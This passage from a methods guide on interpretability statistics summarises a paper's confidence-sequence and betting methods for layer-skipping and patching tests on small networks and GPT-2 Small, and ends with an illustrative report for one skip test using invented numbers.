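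Checking the results early does no harm if the only decision it can trigger is to declare failure. In the 59-prompt design, one flip fails the test, so the experimenter can stop there and skip the remaining runs. The report must still include that flip. Someone who leaves out the prompt that flipped and reports only the earlier ones can claim "no flips" at almost any flip rate.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

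*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) presents a method for experiments in which researchers want to look at results early, focus on likely failures, or compare many candidates. The experimenter defines a population of inputs, a population of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1 for each trial. The method then estimates the average score over both populations.

In a skip test, the score is 1 if the answer flips and 0 if it doesn't, so the average score is the flip rate. In a patching test, the score can be the share of the lost margin that the patch restores, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. If every trial skips the same layers, the population contains only one intervention. If each trial skips a randomly chosen group of layers, the result is an average over groups and gives little information about any one group.

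For a number of trials fixed in advance, Asiaee gives an interval based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score between 0 and 1. The interval is much wider than necessary for flips. With no flips in 100 trials, its upper limit is 13.6%, compared with 3.6% for the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. Asiaee notes that exact binomial intervals also work for yes-or-no scores.

For experiments with early looks, the method uses a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every trial. With at least 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true average. The experimenter can therefore check after each trial and stop at any time. The simpler version spreads the 5% error over all possible looks, allowing

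δ(n) = 6·0.05/(π²n²)

for the look after trial n. These amounts add up to 0.05. The interval extends √(ln(2/δ(n))/(2n)) on either side of the observed average, so no flips in 100 trials leave an upper limit of 26%.

The second version works like a series of bets against each possible flip rate r. The capital starts at 1, and each trial multiplies it by

1 + λ(Y − r),

where Y is the score and λ is a bet between −0.5 and 0.5, chosen from earlier results. If r is the true rate, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The method rules out every r whose capital reaches 20.

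If nothing flips, the best bet is λ = −0.5, and each trial multiplies the capital for r = 10% by 1.05, so the capital passes 20 after 62 trials. Asiaee reports 64 trials for a comparison in which the two networks never disagreed. The two extra trials are probably because the bet starts at 0 and has to grow. Ruling out a rate of 5% took 125 trials. The simpler version needed 889 trials for 10% and 4,172 for 5%. A fixed one-sided binomial test needs 29 and 59, so being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of trials.

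### Targeted sampling and its cost

After seeing some failures, an experimenter may want to test more cases like them, but a plain average would then overstate the flip rate. Asiaee corrects this by weighting the scores. Suppose the population of interventions is split equally between two groups of layers, and skipping layers flips 0% of answers in the first group and 10% in the second, so the true average is 5%. If the experimenter draws 70% of trials as planned and the other 30% from the second group, that group supplies 65% of all trials, and the plain average rises to 6.5%. Multiplying the second group's scores by 0.5/0.65 brings the average back to 5%. Because 70% of trials still follow the original plan, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

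Targeted sampling, which is guided by earlier failures, didn't reduce the typical number of trials in Asiaee's experiments. Asiaee compared it with plain random sampling in five runs per setting. To show that one reduced network agreed with the original less than 70% of the time, random sampling took a median of 88 trials and targeted sampling took 118. To show that another network agreed at least 90% of the time, random sampling took a median of 1,217 trials and targeted sampling took 3,800.

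The simplest correction for a search over several candidates is again Bonferroni. With 32 layers, the capital has to reach 640 instead of 20. If 100 trials produced no flips, the limit for each layer would then be about 13%, roughly twice the fixed-sample limit of 6.3%.

The main experiments used a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and GPT-2 Small. Asiaee reduced the digit network's second hidden layer, swapped randomly chosen internal values between runs on two images, and measured how often the original and reduced networks still made the same prediction. GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences with the right name, and the score was the share of the margin that patching a set of attention heads restored.

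| Test | Average score | Level to show | Trials, betting | Trials, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network, half the units kept | 0.990 | 0.90 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Digit network, half the units kept | 0.990 | 0.95 | 252 | 6,888 |
| GPT-2 Small, 13 heads | 0.972 | 0.90 | 102 | 1,875 |
| GPT-2 Small, 13 heads | 0.972 | 0.95 | 357 | Over 2,000 |
| GPT-2 Small, 3 heads | 0.964 | 0.90 | 110 | Over 2,000 |
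| GPT-2 Small, 3 heads | 0.964 | 0.95 | 840 | Over 2,000 |

The paper counts these trials as forward passes, but a patching trial needs a clean, a corrupted and a patched run, so the actual number of passes may be about three times as high. A restored share of 0.97 could mean that the patch restores 97% of the margin on every prompt, or all of it on 97% of prompts and none on the rest, so it doesn't give a flip rate.

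To test the guarantee, Asiaee ran 500 simulated evaluations, checking the interval after every ten trials and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true average in 96.6% of the evaluations. But the guarantee assumes independently drawn inputs, so prompts that share templates remain a problem.

### Which prompts, model and intervention the interval covers

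A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which prompts were drawn from a population. A million questions about capitals would give a very narrow interval for such questions but no information about sentences containing "not". The result also applies only to the model version tested.

Since different templates can use different circuits, Wu and colleagues doubt that an intervention tested on some templates will work reliably on others. In one of their examples, a patch meant to favour plural verbs made the model favour singular ones, because the patch came from a circuit found on another prompt. Results from Méloux and colleagues are somewhat more reassuring, since paraphrasing the prompts changed the selected connections less than resampling did. But they averaged over many prompts before selecting connections, which can hide differences between templates, while Wu and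 colleagues compared circuits prompt by prompt.

Changing the intervention can matter as much as changing the prompts. The digit network in the table agreed with the original 99% of the time when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. More trials would not bring these figures closer together, because each is correct for its own intervention. Similarly, a narrow interval for skipping layers 20 to 27 at the last position doesn't apply to skipping them throughout the prompt or replacing their output with an average.

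### A report for one skip test

This example uses invented numbers to show what a report on a single skip test should contain.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and intervention | One named version of a 32-layer model; layers 20–27 skipped at the last prompt position only, with an intact cache |
| Population | Four-option science questions in English, answered with one letter |
| Sampling plan | 120 templates drawn at random from a pool of 2,000, one question in each; number fixed beforehand, no early looks |
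| Baseline filter | The intact model's top token must be A, B, C or D; 112 prompts pass, 84 with right answers and 28 with wrong ones |
| Flip definition | Any change in the top token, including a change to something other than a letter |
| Selection rule | The group with the fewest flips among 25 groups of eight layers, chosen on 60 questions from other templates |
| Tolerance | A flip rate of 3%, with one-sided 95% confidence, set beforehand |
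| Counts | 0 flips in 112; median margin down from 4.1 to 2.9 |
| Interval | Upper limit 2.6% for all prompts; 3.5% for right answers and 10.1% for wrong answers, each taken alone |
| Controls | Skipping code with no layers skipped: 0 changes; state patch after layer 27 from a prompt with reordered options: 103 flips in 104; contribution patch from the same prompts: 7 flips in 104 |

A 3% tolerance requires 99 prompts without a flip, so the experimenter planned 120 to allow for up to 21 failing the filter. The patching controls use only the 104 prompts on which reordering the options changed the intact model's answer.

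The experimenter can say with 95% confidence that skipping layers 20 to 27 at the answer position changes this model's answer on fewer than 3% of such questions. The 28 prompts with wrong answers are too few to support the same claim for that group alone. The experimenter also can't call the layers inactive, because skipping them reduced the margin and the contribution patch flipped seven answers.

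If the 120 questions had come from only 12 templates, the report would need to give both numbers, as Miller recommends for clustered questions. Counting templates instead of questions, the limit would be 22% if there were no flips. Publishing each prompt's template, margins and top tokens lets readers redo the calculations with their own assumptions.
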